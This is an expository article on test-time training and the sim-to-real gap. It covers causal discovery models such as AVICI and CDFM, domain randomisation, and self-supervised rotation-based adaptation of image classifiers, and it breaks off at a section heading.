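# Test-time training for models trained on simulated data

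## Learning from simulators and training after the input arrives

Test-time training is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model further after a real input arrives and before the model answers. Developers usually train a model once, freeze its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes) and use the same weights for every later input. Such a static model does well when later inputs resemble its training data. Real inputs often differ from the training data when that data came from a simulator, a program that produces artificial inputs together with their correct labels.

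### Why people train on simulated data

A label is the answer that the model should learn to give, and labels cost money. In street-scene recognition, the label is a map stating whether each pixel shows road, car, pedestrian or something else. *Playing for Data* (Richter, Vineet and colleagues, 2016) reports that human annotators needed about 60 minutes to label each photograph in one standard dataset and 90 minutes in another. Richter and colleagues instead took 25,000 frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and labelled them all in 49 hours, or roughly seven seconds a frame. They estimated that labelling the frames by hand would have taken at least 12 person-years. A person still had to click on patches of the image to name them, and software then copied each name to every other patch with the same underlying game assets. A team that has the scene description can produce labels without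 this manual step.

Simulators can also produce more data than physical robots. Robots break, need supervision and run only in real time, whereas current simulators run thousands of virtual robots at once on graphics processors, according to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025).

For some problems, true labels are almost impossible to obtain. It is hard to measure how each point of a real scene moves from one video frame to the next, so researchers on that problem have relied on synthetic footage for decades. Labels are even harder to obtain for causal discovery, the task of working out from a table of measurements which variables cause which. *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (Lorch, Sussex and colleagues, 2022) notes that few interesting real datasets come with a known causal structure, and that the structures experts do believe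 in may be incomplete or change as knowledge improves.

### Configuring a simulator

A simulator's configuration is the set of settings that determine what data it produces. For a rendered street scene, these include the layout of roads and buildings, the traffic, the surface textures, the lighting and the camera position. Richter and colleagues had to accept the game publisher's choices for nearly all of these settings, while a team that builds its own scenes can choose each one.

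A physics engine computes how bodies move and collide, and its configuration consists mostly of numbers. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used one to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm, the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck, the height of the table, the time between commands, and the noise in the sensors. Let μ be one setting of all these parameters. The engine then supplies a probability p̂(next state | state, action, μ) in place of the true one, p*(next state | state, action), which nobody can write down. The arm learns from a reward instead of labels in the narrow sense. The reward is 0 when the puck is close enough to the target and −1 otherwise.

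In causal discovery, the simulator can be a few lines of code. The code draws arrows between some variables at random, picks an equation for each variable, adds random noise and outputs a table of values, with the arrows as the label. The configuration sets the number and pattern of arrows, whether the equations are limited to straight lines or can include curves, and the noise distribution.

### The sim-to-real gap

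Some of these settings will be wrong. Most robot simulators treat the links of an arm as perfectly rigid, for instance, though real links bend and vibrate under load. Any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the test data is a distribution shift, and the damage that the shift does to a simulator-trained model is its sim-to-real gap. For a model f that makes predictions,

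gap(f) = error of f on real test data − error of f on simulated test data,

where f saw neither test set in training. A model that mislabels 5% of fresh simulated images and 20% of real ones has a gap of 15 percentage points.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two gaps that people often confuse. The "reality gap" is the difference between the simulated and real environments. The "performance gap" is specific to a policy π, a rule that turns observations into actions. It equals |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the policy's average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The sim-to-real gap is a performance gap. The environments can differ a good deal without much loss of performance, provided the policy is robust to the differences. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact replica of the world is neither achievable nor necessary.

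A small gap doesn't by itself show that a model is good, since a model that does equally badly on simulated and real data has a gap of zero. The error on real data has to be reported too. The gap is also hard to measure because that requires real inputs with true labels, the lack of which is why people build simulators.

### Training after the input arrives

Developers can try to close the gap in advance, by making the simulator more faithful or by training across widely varied settings in the hope that reality falls somewhere among them (domain randomisation). Both approaches require them to anticipate the real inputs. Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training*, a doctoral thesis, starts from the complaint that a frozen model must prepare for every possible future although only one is going to happen. The alternative is to wait for that one and train on it. The order of events is this:

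1. Developers train a model on simulated data, which gives weights θ₀.
2. The test instance x arrives. It is the one real input to answer, and it may be an image, a stream of robot observations or an entire dataset. Usually it has no label.
3. A procedure derives a temporary training set D(x) from x.
4. Training on D(x) turns θ₀ into new weights θ(x).
5. The model computes its answer to x with the weights θ(x).

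*Adapting Like Humans* (2025) gives a general formula for the fourth step:

θ(x) = argmin over θ of Σ L(d; θ), summed over all d in D(x),

where L is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training item d. In practice nobody runs this minimisation to the end. Sun's standard version starts at θ₀ and takes ten small gradient steps, so the result stays close to the original model. In other versions a fresh model learns from D(x) alone, and then the first step drops out. What all of them share is their use of what Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data*, describe as a window between access to the test data and the inference itself.

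Almost all of the difficulty is in the third step. In Sun's earliest method, from 2020, a program rotates the test image and the network predicts the angle. This task is self-supervised because its labels come from the input itself.

After the model answers, the operator can discard θ(x) and return to θ₀, or carry θ(x) over to the next input. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these choices episodic and continual. Resetting confines a bad update to one input. Carrying the weights over helps when successive inputs come from similar conditions, but errors can accumulate.

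Sun offers two intuitions for why test-time training should help, and admits that they conflict. The first is that the test instance is a small, noisy sample from a distribution that the training data missed, so training on it teaches the model something about that distribution. If so, the method should help only under distribution shift, and should help more when more test inputs are available at once. The second is that a model that has to handle just one input doesn't need to use any of its capacity for the rest of the input space, so the method should help even without a shift. Sun reports that most of the thesis's results support the distribution-shift explanation, but still prefers the capacity explanation.

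The distribution-shift account is the natural starting point for simulator-trained models. It also suggests that the size of the test instance matters. A table with several hundred rows can provide a lot of information about the process that generated it, while one photograph provides little about the camera and weather that produced it.

### Fine-tuning, in-context learning and a shared name

Ordinary fine-tuning also continues a model's training on real data, but the developer collects the examples beforehand, normally with labels, and produces one new set of weights for all later inputs. Test-time training doesn't need examples collected in advance, and the weights can differ from one input to the next. The distinction is less clear when a deployed system saves its inputs for later use. Niu and colleagues classify such cases by when the improvement becomes available. If it comes only through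 a separate round of offline training, they do not count it as learning at test time, because the running system gains nothing in the meantime.

In in-context learning, a language model continues the pattern of worked examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *Sensi* (2026), a paper on game-playing agents, distinguishes test-time training, which updates parameters by gradient steps, from accumulating knowledge in the prompt, which leaves them unchanged. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) explains why the difference matters. Researchers often interpret in-context learning as amortised inference, in which the model learns a rule for turning evidence into an answer during training, so that each new case needs only a single pass through the network. The rule is then fixed, and it is hard to correct if the training data made the wrong things look likely. With simulated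 data, the simulator's configuration determines what looks likely.

The name also belongs to something rather different. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, introduced "TTT layers", components of a neural network for processing long sequences. A conventional recurrent network carries a fixed-size summary of everything it has read so far. In a TTT layer that summary is itself the weights W of a small model, which take a gradient step at each token (a word or piece of a word):

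W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t),

with η the step size and ℓ a self-supervised loss. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, apply the idea to part of a whole language model, which keeps training on next-word prediction as it reads. On contexts of 128,000 tokens their model ran 2.7 times faster than one with full attention, the standard mechanism that looks back over every earlier token. Weights really do change at test time here, but as a form of memory. Developers train the network from the outset with these updates running inside it, and no mismatch between training data and reality needs to exist for them to be useful. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) accordingly treats the long-context work as a separate line of research.

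### Causal graphs, and why data can leave them undecided

Causal discovery needs more introduction than images or robots, because its labels are less familiar. A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no path of arrows leading back to its start. A structural causal model (SCM) adds to the graph an equation for each variable,

X_i = f_i(direct causes of X_i, ε_i),

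and a distribution for each noise term ε_i, which stands for everything the model leaves out. In the basic version, which Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, adopt, the noise terms are independent of one another.

Take rainfall R, soil moisture S and plant height H, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that rain wets the soil and wet soil makes plants grow:

- R = ε_R, with noise variance 1
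- S = 0.8 R + ε_S, with noise variance 0.36
- H = 0.5 S + ε_H, with noise variance 0.75

Suppose all the noise is normally distributed. Then R and S have correlation 0.8, S and H have correlation 0.5, and R and H have correlation 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Reversing every arrow, so that plant height determines soil moisture and soil moisture determines rainfall, gives H = ε_H, S = 0.5 H + ε_S and R = 0.8 S + ε_R. With noise variances of 1, 0.75 and 0.36, this model has the same correlations as the original. So does a model in which soil moisture causes both rainfall and plant height. Means, variances and correlations completely determine a joint normal distribution, so no statistical test can tell the three models apart, however many rows the table has. Outside knowledge is needed to rule out the models in which plant height or soil moisture causes rainfall.

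In a fourth graph, rainfall (R) and plant height (H) both cause soil moisture, and nothing else links them. R and H are then independent, so their correlation is 0 under this model, and the table's correlation of 0.4 refutes it.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, show that the problem does not depend on normal distributions. Because P(a)P(b|a) = P(a,b) = P(b)P(a|b), the probabilities for an arrow in one direction can be converted into probabilities for the other. They prove that two graphs are equivalent in this way, now called Markov equivalent, exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. A v-structure, as it is now usually called, is a place where arrows from two variables with no link between them meet at a third.

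Squires and Uhler state that, without assumptions about the form of the equations, observational data in general identify the true graph only up to its equivalence class. Extra assumptions or an experiment can distinguish between graphs in the same class. *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses uniform noise in its linear test models because non-normal noise makes the direction of a linear effect detectable in the data. In an experiment, one could irrigate the field and see whether the plants or the rainfall respond.

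### Supervised causal learning

Traditional methods search for a graph that fits the dataset at hand, but the number of possible graphs grows very fast with the number of variables. *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience* points out that six variables already allow more than three million graphs. Supervised causal learning (SCL) replaces the search with prediction. A simulator draws many random SCMs and samples a dataset D from each, producing pairs of D and its graph G. From these pairs, a neural network learns to map a table of n rows and d variables to a d × d grid that has a 1 wherever one variable directly causes another. The trained network then predicts the graph for a new table in one pass.

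Lorch and colleagues formulate the training objective for their model, AVICI, in terms that make the simulator's role plain. The configuration amounts to two distributions, p(G) over graphs and p(D | G) over the datasets that a graph produces, and training maximises

E over G from p(G), E over D from p(D | G), of log q(G | D),

where E denotes an average and q(G | D) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct graph. The ideal network would output p(G | D), the probability of each graph given the data, *according to the simulator*. In the rainfall example, suppose the simulator generates the three equivalent models equally often. The ideal network then gives each of them one third, and the arrow from rainfall to soil moisture, which occurs in only one of the three, gets a probability of 1/3. Take the model in which plants cause rain out of the simulator and the same table yields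 1/2. The data have not changed at all. Where the data leave the graph undecided, the configuration decides, and a static model applies that decision to every real dataset it meets.

Test-time training could correct this by moving the model towards the process that produced the dataset in hand, but only if D(x) contains something worth learning. The test instance has no label, and Niu and colleagues observe that a method without true labels has to construct a substitute objective that tracks performance on the real task. One substitute is to train the model towards its own confident predictions, which can entrench confident mistakes. Another is to reconstruct hidden parts of the input, which may improve a skill that has little to do with the task. A third is to train on new simulated data. Their labels are correct for the simulated cases, but those cases may not resemble the real one.

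## Why simulator-trained models fail on real inputs

Write p(x, y; c) for the distribution of inputs x and labels y that a simulator produces under configuration c. Developers seldom train on a single configuration. They draw c from some range, with probabilities ρ(c), so the model learns from a mixture:

p_train(x, y) = the average of p(x, y; c) over c drawn from ρ.

Real cases follow a different distribution, p*(x, y), which nobody fully knows. It can differ from the simulator's distribution for four reasons, and each needs a different fix.

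### Four causes of failure

The mildest problem occurs when some configuration c* would reproduce reality exactly, but ρ gives it little or no weight. For example, *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) simulates linear effects with strengths between 0.5 and 3, positive or negative. A real effect of strength 0.1 is also linear, but the training data contain no effects that weak.

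A simulator's equations can also have the wrong form. In the earlier field example, real plants can drown, so their height rises with soil moisture and then falls. A simulator that can only relate height to moisture by a straight line can't reproduce that pattern, whatever the line's slope.

A third possibility is that the simulator omits something that affects the real data. Suppose trees shade one side of the field. Shade keeps the soil moist and stunts the plants, so if nobody recorded it, it is a hidden common cause of soil moisture and plant growth. A simulator without hidden causes can produce the resulting association only through causal links among the recorded variables. Robot simulators with perfectly rigid arms have the same kind of defect, because they omit the bending of real arms.

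Finally, the simulated process may be right, but real measurements may distort it through sensor noise, rounding or missing entries. In the rainfall model, the correlations were 0.8 between rainfall and soil moisture, 0.5 between moisture and plant height, and 0.4 between rainfall and height. Rain affects height only through moisture, so 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, and rainfall has no association with height beyond what moisture explains. If the moisture probe adds random error with variance 1, equal to the variance of moisture, both correlations with moisture shrink by a factor of √2, to about 0.57 and 0.35, while the correlation between rainfall and height stays at 0.4. The difference becomes 0.4 − 0.57 × 0.35 ≈ 0.2. In a simulator without measurement error, a difference of that size is evidence of a direct link between rainfall and height. The real field has no such link, and collecting more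 rows strengthens the false evidence.

A simulator is misspecified when no value of c reproduces p*, because its equations are wrong, parts are missing, or it omits measurement effects. Whether a given failure counts as misspecification depends on how the simulator is written. If the programmer adds curved equations as an option, a curved real relationship is just another setting, which ρ may or may not cover.

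### What more simulated data can cure

Training on more examples from the same ρ brings a network closer to the ideal predictor for p_train. This removes the errors caused by too few examples, which also appear on fresh simulated data, but it doesn't remove any of the four causes. The sim-to-real gap may even widen, because the error on simulated tests keeps falling while the error on real inputs stays the same.

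Training on data from a wider ρ can fix the first cause, at least in principle. The other three require changes to the program itself, such as new families of equations, hidden variables, or a model of the sensor. Without these fixes, there is no general reason to expect a network to give sensible answers. If an input has zero probability under p_train, training doesn't constrain the network's answer. If the probability is small but not zero, the ideal predictor picks the closest simulated explanation, and can be very confident in it.

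### AVICI on familiar and unfamiliar data

Supervised causal learning is good for measuring these effects because researchers can change one part of the simulator while keeping the rest fixed. Deng and colleagues began with the publicly released version of AVICI, the network that predicts a causal graph from a table in one pass. Its training data came from graphs of up to 100 variables, with linear and nonlinear equations and normal, Laplace and Cauchy noise.

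The measure is AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen true arrow scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. For comparison, Deng and colleagues ran six classical methods that work on each dataset separately. One was PC, which removes the link between two variables when a statistical test finds them independent given some of the other variables.

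| Test data | AVICI | PC | Best of the six classical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random smooth curves, normal noise | 97.8 | 61.1 | 87.6 |
| Linear equations, uniform noise | 75.6 | 60.9 | 82.2 |
| Chebyshev polynomials, normal noise | 81.7 | 59.8 | 72.3 |
| SynTReN, a gene-network simulator | 65.4 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Sachs, real protein measurements | 62.3 | 67.1 | 67.1 |

AVICI is close to perfect on the first row, which resembles its training data. The second row has similar equations but adds uniform noise, which is unlike the training data. AVICI's score falls by 22 points there and varies much more, with a standard deviation of 13.8 compared with 1.3 in the first row. Data unlike the training data don't always reverse the ranking, though, because AVICI still beats every classical method on polynomial equations, which also differ from those it was trained on.

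The last row matters for practice because it uses real data. The Sachs dataset has 853 measurements of 11 proteins, with a graph that biologists agreed on. Deng and colleagues describe AVICI's score there as a collapse, which is fair compared with 97.8. But all six classical methods scored between 61.8 and 67.1, so AVICI lost the large advantage it had in simulation and ended up in the middle of a group that does poorly. The five-point gap between AVICI and PC comes from one table with one reference graph, so it depends on rather few arrows. The gap also changes with the measure used. PC leads by 0.46 to 0.23 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, but AVICI is slightly ahead on the area under the precision-recall curve.

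The protein result also doesn't show which of the four causes was responsible, because the cells may follow different equations from the simulator's while the measurements also miss some proteins and contain instrument noise.

### Changing one component at a time

To separate the components, Deng and colleagues trained new networks on narrow simulators. Each training set had 2,000 simulated tables of 200 rows. They varied the graph type, the noise and the form of the equations, which they call the mechanism. Graphs were either Erdős–Rényi, where every possible link is equally likely, or scale-free, where a few hub variables have most of the links. Mechanisms were linear functions, random smooth curves or polynomials.

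In the matched condition, training and test tables come from the same distribution. Each shifted condition changes only one component. In a graph shift, the model trains on one graph type and is tested on the other. In a noise shift, it trains, for example, on uniform noise and is tested on normal noise. In a mechanism shift, it trains on polynomials and is tested on smooth curves, or the reverse. For the linear tests, the training data had smooth curves.

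All three shifts reduced performance with the AVICI architecture, and the mechanism shift reduced it most. Deng and colleagues then repeated the test with SiCL, a network that compares variables in pairs. SiCL's task was easier because it had to predict only which variables were linked, not the direction of each link. Its AUROC scores were as follows:

| Test data | Matched | Graph shift | Noise shift | Mechanism shift | New combinations |
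|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curves, Erdős–Rényi | 82.1 | 66.4 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 64.4 |
| Smooth curves, scale-free | 100.0 | 85.4 | 91.7 | 66.5 | 74.4 |
| Linear, Erdős–Rényi | 81.4 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 | 66.7 |
| Linear, scale-free | 100.0 | 94.0 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 82.7 |
| Polynomials, Erdős–Rényi | 94.3 | 73.0 | 88.6 | 76.1 | 85.6 |
| Polynomials, scale-free | 100.0 | 92.9 | 89.3 | 58.4 | 91.2 |
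| Average | 93.0 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 67.7 | 77.5 |

The mechanism shift is the worst of the three shifts in four of the six rows. Its effect is clearest on the polynomial data with scale-free graphs. A network trained on polynomials found every link there, but one trained on smooth curves, with the same kind of graph and the same noise, scored 58.4, not far above guessing. A person might not notice the difference between the two kinds of curve in a scatter plot.

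The last column shows results for new combinations of familiar components. The training set contained every graph type, every mechanism and both normal and uniform noise, but never in the combinations used for the test. For example, smooth curves came only with uniform noise in training and only with normal noise in the test. The average fell from 93.0 to 77.5, a slightly larger loss than from an unfamiliar graph type or unfamiliar noise. The loss should have been small if the network had learned to recognise each component separately.

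Deng and colleagues conclude that the networks memorise whole configurations, but part of their evidence has another explanation. The only linear tables in the mixed training set had normal noise, and the direction of some arrows usually can't be determined from such tables. A network trained on them may therefore learn to leave directions undecided in linear data, even though the uniform noise in the test data makes them identifiable. This doesn't explain the SiCL experiment, which ignores direction and in which performance still fell. In both experiments, however, the networks also differed in how many training tables they had per combination. The mixed set's 2,000 tables were spread over six combinations, roughly 330 for each, while the matched network had 2,000 from the combination used in the test.

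Drawing the graph, mechanism and noise independently is also an easy way to ensure that a simulator doesn't systematically leave out any combination. It is less clear whether a finite training run can cover enough combinations, because the numbers of options for each component multiply. A benchmark with 10 graph families, 16 mechanism families and 15 noise families has 2,400 combinations, and more if the mechanism can differ between variables.

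### Domain randomisation

The natural response to all this is domain randomisation. The developer chooses a broad ρ and looks for the single model f that does best on average across it:

minimise over f: the average of L(f(x), y), over c from ρ and over (x, y) from p(x, y; c).

Peng and colleagues trained policies in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm. A policy trained at one fixed setting of the physics never got the puck to its target on the real arm. A policy with a memory of its recent observations, trained across the 95 randomised parameters, succeeded in 89% of its real trials. Nobody had to measure the real puck's friction accurately, because training across a range of simulated friction values had prepared the policy for it.

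Randomising the simulator over a wider range of conditions can make a model less accurate in each one. Suppose a robot must push a puck with a force of 2 newtons on a slippery table and 6 newtons on a rough one, and trains on both equally often. If its input doesn't reveal which table it is on, the answer with the smallest average squared error is 4 newtons, which is wrong on both. If it can see how far the puck slid after the last push, it can work out the friction and choose the right force. Randomisation therefore works best when the input contains information about the conditions being varied.

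Even the widest ρ, however, covers only what p(x, y; c) can express. Randomising the friction of a rigid arm doesn't make it bend.

### Mixing causal models

Montagna and colleagues tested the same remedy on the problem of deciding whether X causes Y or Y causes X. They used CSIvA, another network that learns from simulated tables to predict causal graphs. They trained each network on 15,000 tables of 1,500 rows. The error is the share of test tables for which the network picked the wrong direction, so random guessing gives 0.5.

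CSIvA made almost no errors in most cases when tested on new tables from its training distribution, but its error was close to 0.5 on a mechanism absent from training. Nothing it had learned about direction in linear data helped with nonlinear data, or vice versa. Its results on unfamiliar noise were mixed and hard to predict.

Montagna and colleagues then trained networks on a mixture of mechanisms, keeping the total at 15,000 tables. Error on both linear and nonlinear tests was about 0.2, compared with roughly 0.5 for a network trained on the wrong single mechanism. Since the amount of data was the same, the gain came entirely from variety. Mixing six noise distributions brought the error below 0.1 in nearly every test.

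There is a limit to this, which they illustrate with an example adapted from earlier work. Let X and a noise term N be independent, both with the Gumbel density exp(−z − e^(−z)), and let Y = −X + N. This is a linear model in which X causes Y. The joint density of the two variables is

exp(−2x − y − e^(−x)(1 + e^(−y))).

Now suppose Y is the cause and has a logistic distribution, and let X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) + M, where the noise M is independent of Y and has density exp(−2m − e^(−m)). The joint density of X and Y is the density of Y times the density of M at m = x − log(1 + e^(−y)), which gives the same expression as before. So a linear model with X as the cause and a nonlinear model with Y as the cause produce the same distribution of data.

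Networks trained only on the linear version of this model, or only on the nonlinear version, learned to give the right direction. A network trained on equal numbers of both had an error of about 0.5. When both mechanisms are possible, every table has a second explanation that fits it equally well, and no amount of data of either kind can rule that explanation out. The networks trained on one version looked better only because their simulators excluded the second explanation in advance.

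Montagna and colleagues argue that such coincidences are rare, since the cases that leave the direction undecided form a negligible part of a broad family of models with additive noise. This is a reasonable argument for mixing, but it doesn't extend to arbitrary equations. If any equation is allowed, any joint distribution of two variables fits a causal model in each direction, as Qiao, Cai and colleagues recall in *CDFM* (2026). A simulator that could produce every possible causal model would therefore teach a network nothing about direction from two variables alone.

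### Causal foundation models

Several groups pursued wide training on a much larger scale in 2026. They call the results causal discovery foundation models: large networks that train once on very diverse simulated tables and then handle any new table with frozen weights. (The shorter phrase "causal foundation model" often refers to networks that estimate the effect of a treatment, which are the subject of the tutorial by Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), *Causal Foundation Models*.)

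CDFM's simulator addresses all four causes of failure. It draws from six types of random graph and many noise distributions. Its equations include linear functions, smooth curves, probability tables for categorical variables and formulas inspired by physics. Some simulated datasets get extra measurement error or coarse rounding. Hidden common causes appear in 15% of training batches, and half of the batches may have missing entries.

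Qiao and colleagues report that CDFM scored an AUROC of 95.2 on the light tunnel of Causal Chamber, a physical apparatus whose builders know its causal structure. AVICI scored 42.3 and found no correct causal arrows. This is strong evidence for wide training, because the frozen CDFM model handled real sensors it had never seen. CDFM's result is less impressive on 95 of the Tübingen pairs, a collection of real two-variable problems from many fields. It gave the right causal direction for 67% of them, compared with 49% for AVICI and 50% for guessing.

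Qiao and colleagues also checked that broad training had not made CDFM predict causal directions that the data can't determine. They fine-tuned copies of CDFM on data of the form y = x + bx³ + noise. When b = 0 and the noise is normal, the data can't determine the direction, and accuracy stayed around 50%. Adding a slight curve, with b at least 0.1 in size, raised accuracy to at least 97%. But a specialized method can still do better on the data it was designed for. On linear data, DirectLiNGAM, a classical algorithm for linear equations with non-normal noise, had an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for CDFM.

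*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) tested a model with 139 million parameters on 14 real and semi-synthetic datasets. The model had the best average on all four measures. Its lead was clear in AUROC, at 88.3 against 85.6 for CDFM, and narrow in F1, at 0.531 against 0.516 for a classical search method called GRaSP. The model had the best F1 on only three of the 14 datasets, the same number as GRaSP.

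Besides the raw table, FoundCause receives 45 statistics for each pair of variables, which researchers chose because they carry clues about dependence and direction. When Blöbaum and colleagues retrained the network on the same simulator without these statistics, F1 on the 14 datasets fell from 0.531 to 0.169. They trained each variant only once, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Diverse simulated data was not enough to produce features that carried over to other data, and a good part of the transfer came from decades of human work on which statistics to use.

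FoundCause has a separate output for pairs of variables that share an unrecorded cause. This output had an F1 of 0.299 on tables from FoundCause's own simulator, but only 0.087 when Blöbaum and colleagues hid a random 15% of the variables in each of the 14 benchmark datasets. Other methods also struggled on these datasets. CDFM scored 0.052, and FCI, a classical algorithm that allows for hidden causes, scored 0.064. Still, including hidden causes in the simulator evidently does not ensure that the network will recognise them in real data.

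Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) addressed the conflict between width and ambiguity more deliberately in *DAG-FM*. Their simulator lets each variable in a graph have a different kind of equation, but draws mostly from four families. For these families, they prove that the data determine the graph if there are no hidden causes and some further conditions hold. They also added a general family without this guarantee because it seemed to work in practice. DAG-FM had an F1 of 0.67 on tables from its own simulator, 0.62 on Causal Chamber and 0.42 on the Sachs proteins. In the same comparison, FoundCause and TabCausal, another pretrained model, each reached 0.33 on the Sachs data. The 2026 models had therefore improved on the protein data, but performance was still much lower on real cells than on simulated data.

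### Rankings that change with the data

Each of these groups chose its own tests, and each found that its own model did best overall. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, ran 18 methods under one protocol. Their benchmark has 1,000 synthetic causal models of the usual kind. Another 100, which they call semantic, describe everyday processes such as how households respond to wildfire smoke. A further 100 build on scientific formulas, such as the one that converts a barometer reading to sea-level pressure. They added 13 real datasets with published graphs as a check. These are the F1 scores of three pretrained models on observational data:

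| Model | Synthetic | Semantic | Formula-based | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

FoundCause is far ahead on all the synthetic data but last of the three models on real data. CDFM has mediocre scores on synthetic data, but they barely drop on real data, where it is the best of all the methods. Choosing a model by its synthetic score would therefore have led to the wrong choice for real data. When the methods could use data from experiments, TabCausal overtook CDFM, scoring 0.46 on the real datasets that included such data.

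Li and colleagues did not test whether CDFM's simulated rounding and measurement error explain this. Their real-data averages are also fragile. Each method's scores vary widely across datasets, so a few datasets can determine how the methods rank. The published graphs come from experts or experiments and may also contain mistakes.

The result seems to contradict the first place that Blöbaum and colleagues reported for FoundCause. The choice of datasets probably explains much of the difference. Their 14 datasets include standard networks such as Asia and Insurance, where experts drew the graph and a computer generated the data. The 13 in CausalArena include tables of abalone measurements, car fuel consumption and ozone levels. Such semi-synthetic datasets as Asia and Insurance can test whether a model handles a realistic graph, but their data still come from equations somebody wrote, so they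 include faulty sensors or unrecorded influences only if somebody added them.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the pretrained models did well only on familiar simulators. They compared each model's documented training data with the benchmark's categories. FoundCause's training covers 13 of the 16 mechanism families, and AVICI's covers two. They then compared each model's F1 on the categories it had not trained on with the average F1 of four classical graph-search methods. FoundCause scored about 60% above that average, the same lead it had on familiar categories. TabCausal scored 22% above it, and AVICI scored 25% below.

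This is the best evidence in favour of wide training. A sufficiently broad simulator can prepare a network for graphs, equations and noise that the simulator never produced, unlike the narrow networks in the shift experiments. Yet FoundCause is also the model that had the sharp fall on real data. If unfamiliar mechanisms and noise were the whole problem, it should have performed well there. Its failure suggests that something else in the real tables caused the fall, and the obvious candidates are measurement effects and parts of reality missing from the simulator. Both are hard to simulate without knowing what to include.

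More rows help the pretrained models only up to a point. On simulated tables with 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. The F1 of CauScale, another pretrained network, fell from 0.41 with 1,000–2,000 rows to 0.35 with 10,000.

### A search that relies on a frozen model

A method can also do a lot of computation on the test dataset and still inherit the simulator's mistakes. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (Sypniewski, Olko and colleagues, 2025) searches for a causal graph separately for each dataset. It judges a candidate graph by how well each variable can be predicted from its supposed causes, and it measures this with TabPFN, a frozen network trained to make predictions on simulated tables.

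They count how many links differ between the predicted and the true graph, after allowing for link directions that the data cannot determine. On synthetic graphs with 10 variables and 20 links, their method averaged 1.4 differences, compared with 18.4 for PC. On a real dataset from Causal Chambers with 20 variables, it had 44, compared with 38 for PC. On SERGIO, a simulator of gene activity with equations designed by experts, the two methods were about equal. The Chambers result concerns a single graph, so PC's small lead there means little, but the new method's large advantage on synthetic graphs had disappeared.

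Sypniewski and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's training data caused the failure on real data. The training tables came from random causal models much like the ones in their synthetic tests, but apparently not much like a physical apparatus or a cell. The search used the real dataset thousands of times, but the weights used to score each graph did not change after training on simulated data. They propose next to fine-tune the network for each scientific domain or build a new simulator for it.

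## Self-supervised training on the test image

Updating a network's weights on an unlabelled test image requires a training signal. A self-supervised task, such as predicting how far a copy of the image has been rotated, is the easiest way to get one. The hard part is finding a task where training also improves the network's predictions on its main task.

### One encoder with two heads

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the basic method. It divides an image classifier into an encoder, the early layers that turn pixels into features, and a main head, the later layers that turn features into a class such as "dog". A second head, attached to the same encoder, predicts whether a program has rotated the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

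Let θ_e, θ_m and θ_s be the weights of the encoder, the main head and the self-supervised head. Before deployment, Sun and colleagues train all three on labelled photographs (x_i, y_i):

minimise over θ_e, θ_m, θ_s: (1/n) Σ [ l_m(x_i, y_i; θ_e, θ_m) + l_s(x_i; θ_e, θ_s) ].

The main loss l_m penalises wrong classes and the self-supervised loss l_s penalises wrong angles. When a test image x arrives, nobody knows its class, so only the second loss is available:

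minimise over θ_e: l_s(x; θ_e, θ_s).

A program makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the test image x, rotates them, and takes ten gradient steps on the encoder to reduce the rotation loss. The main head then classifies x from the new features. Its weights haven't changed, so the method depends on the two tasks sharing useful features. It helps when the encoder updates that reduce the rotation loss also reduce the main loss.

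The standard version resets the encoder after each image, while the online version keeps the updated weights and takes one training step per image. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, the online version more than tripled accuracy on many of the corruptions. Accuracy was still rising near the end of the 50,000 images.

Some of the benefit comes from adding the rotation task to ordinary training. A classifier trained without this task got 17.4% of images wrong on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photographs that other researchers collected to match an older test set as closely as possible. Training with the rotation task and then freezing the weights reduced the error to 16.7%, and updating the weights on each test image reduced it to 15.9%. The updates therefore account for about half of the improvement.

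The task must also be neither trivial nor impossible for the given image. On a set of video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left it at 70.2% on airplanes. Sun found that most of the airplane images had black margins on two sides, so a model could predict the rotation angle without recognising the object. The task can also be too hard, because even a person often can't tell whether a picture of a plane in open sky is the right way up.

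### Reconstructing hidden patches

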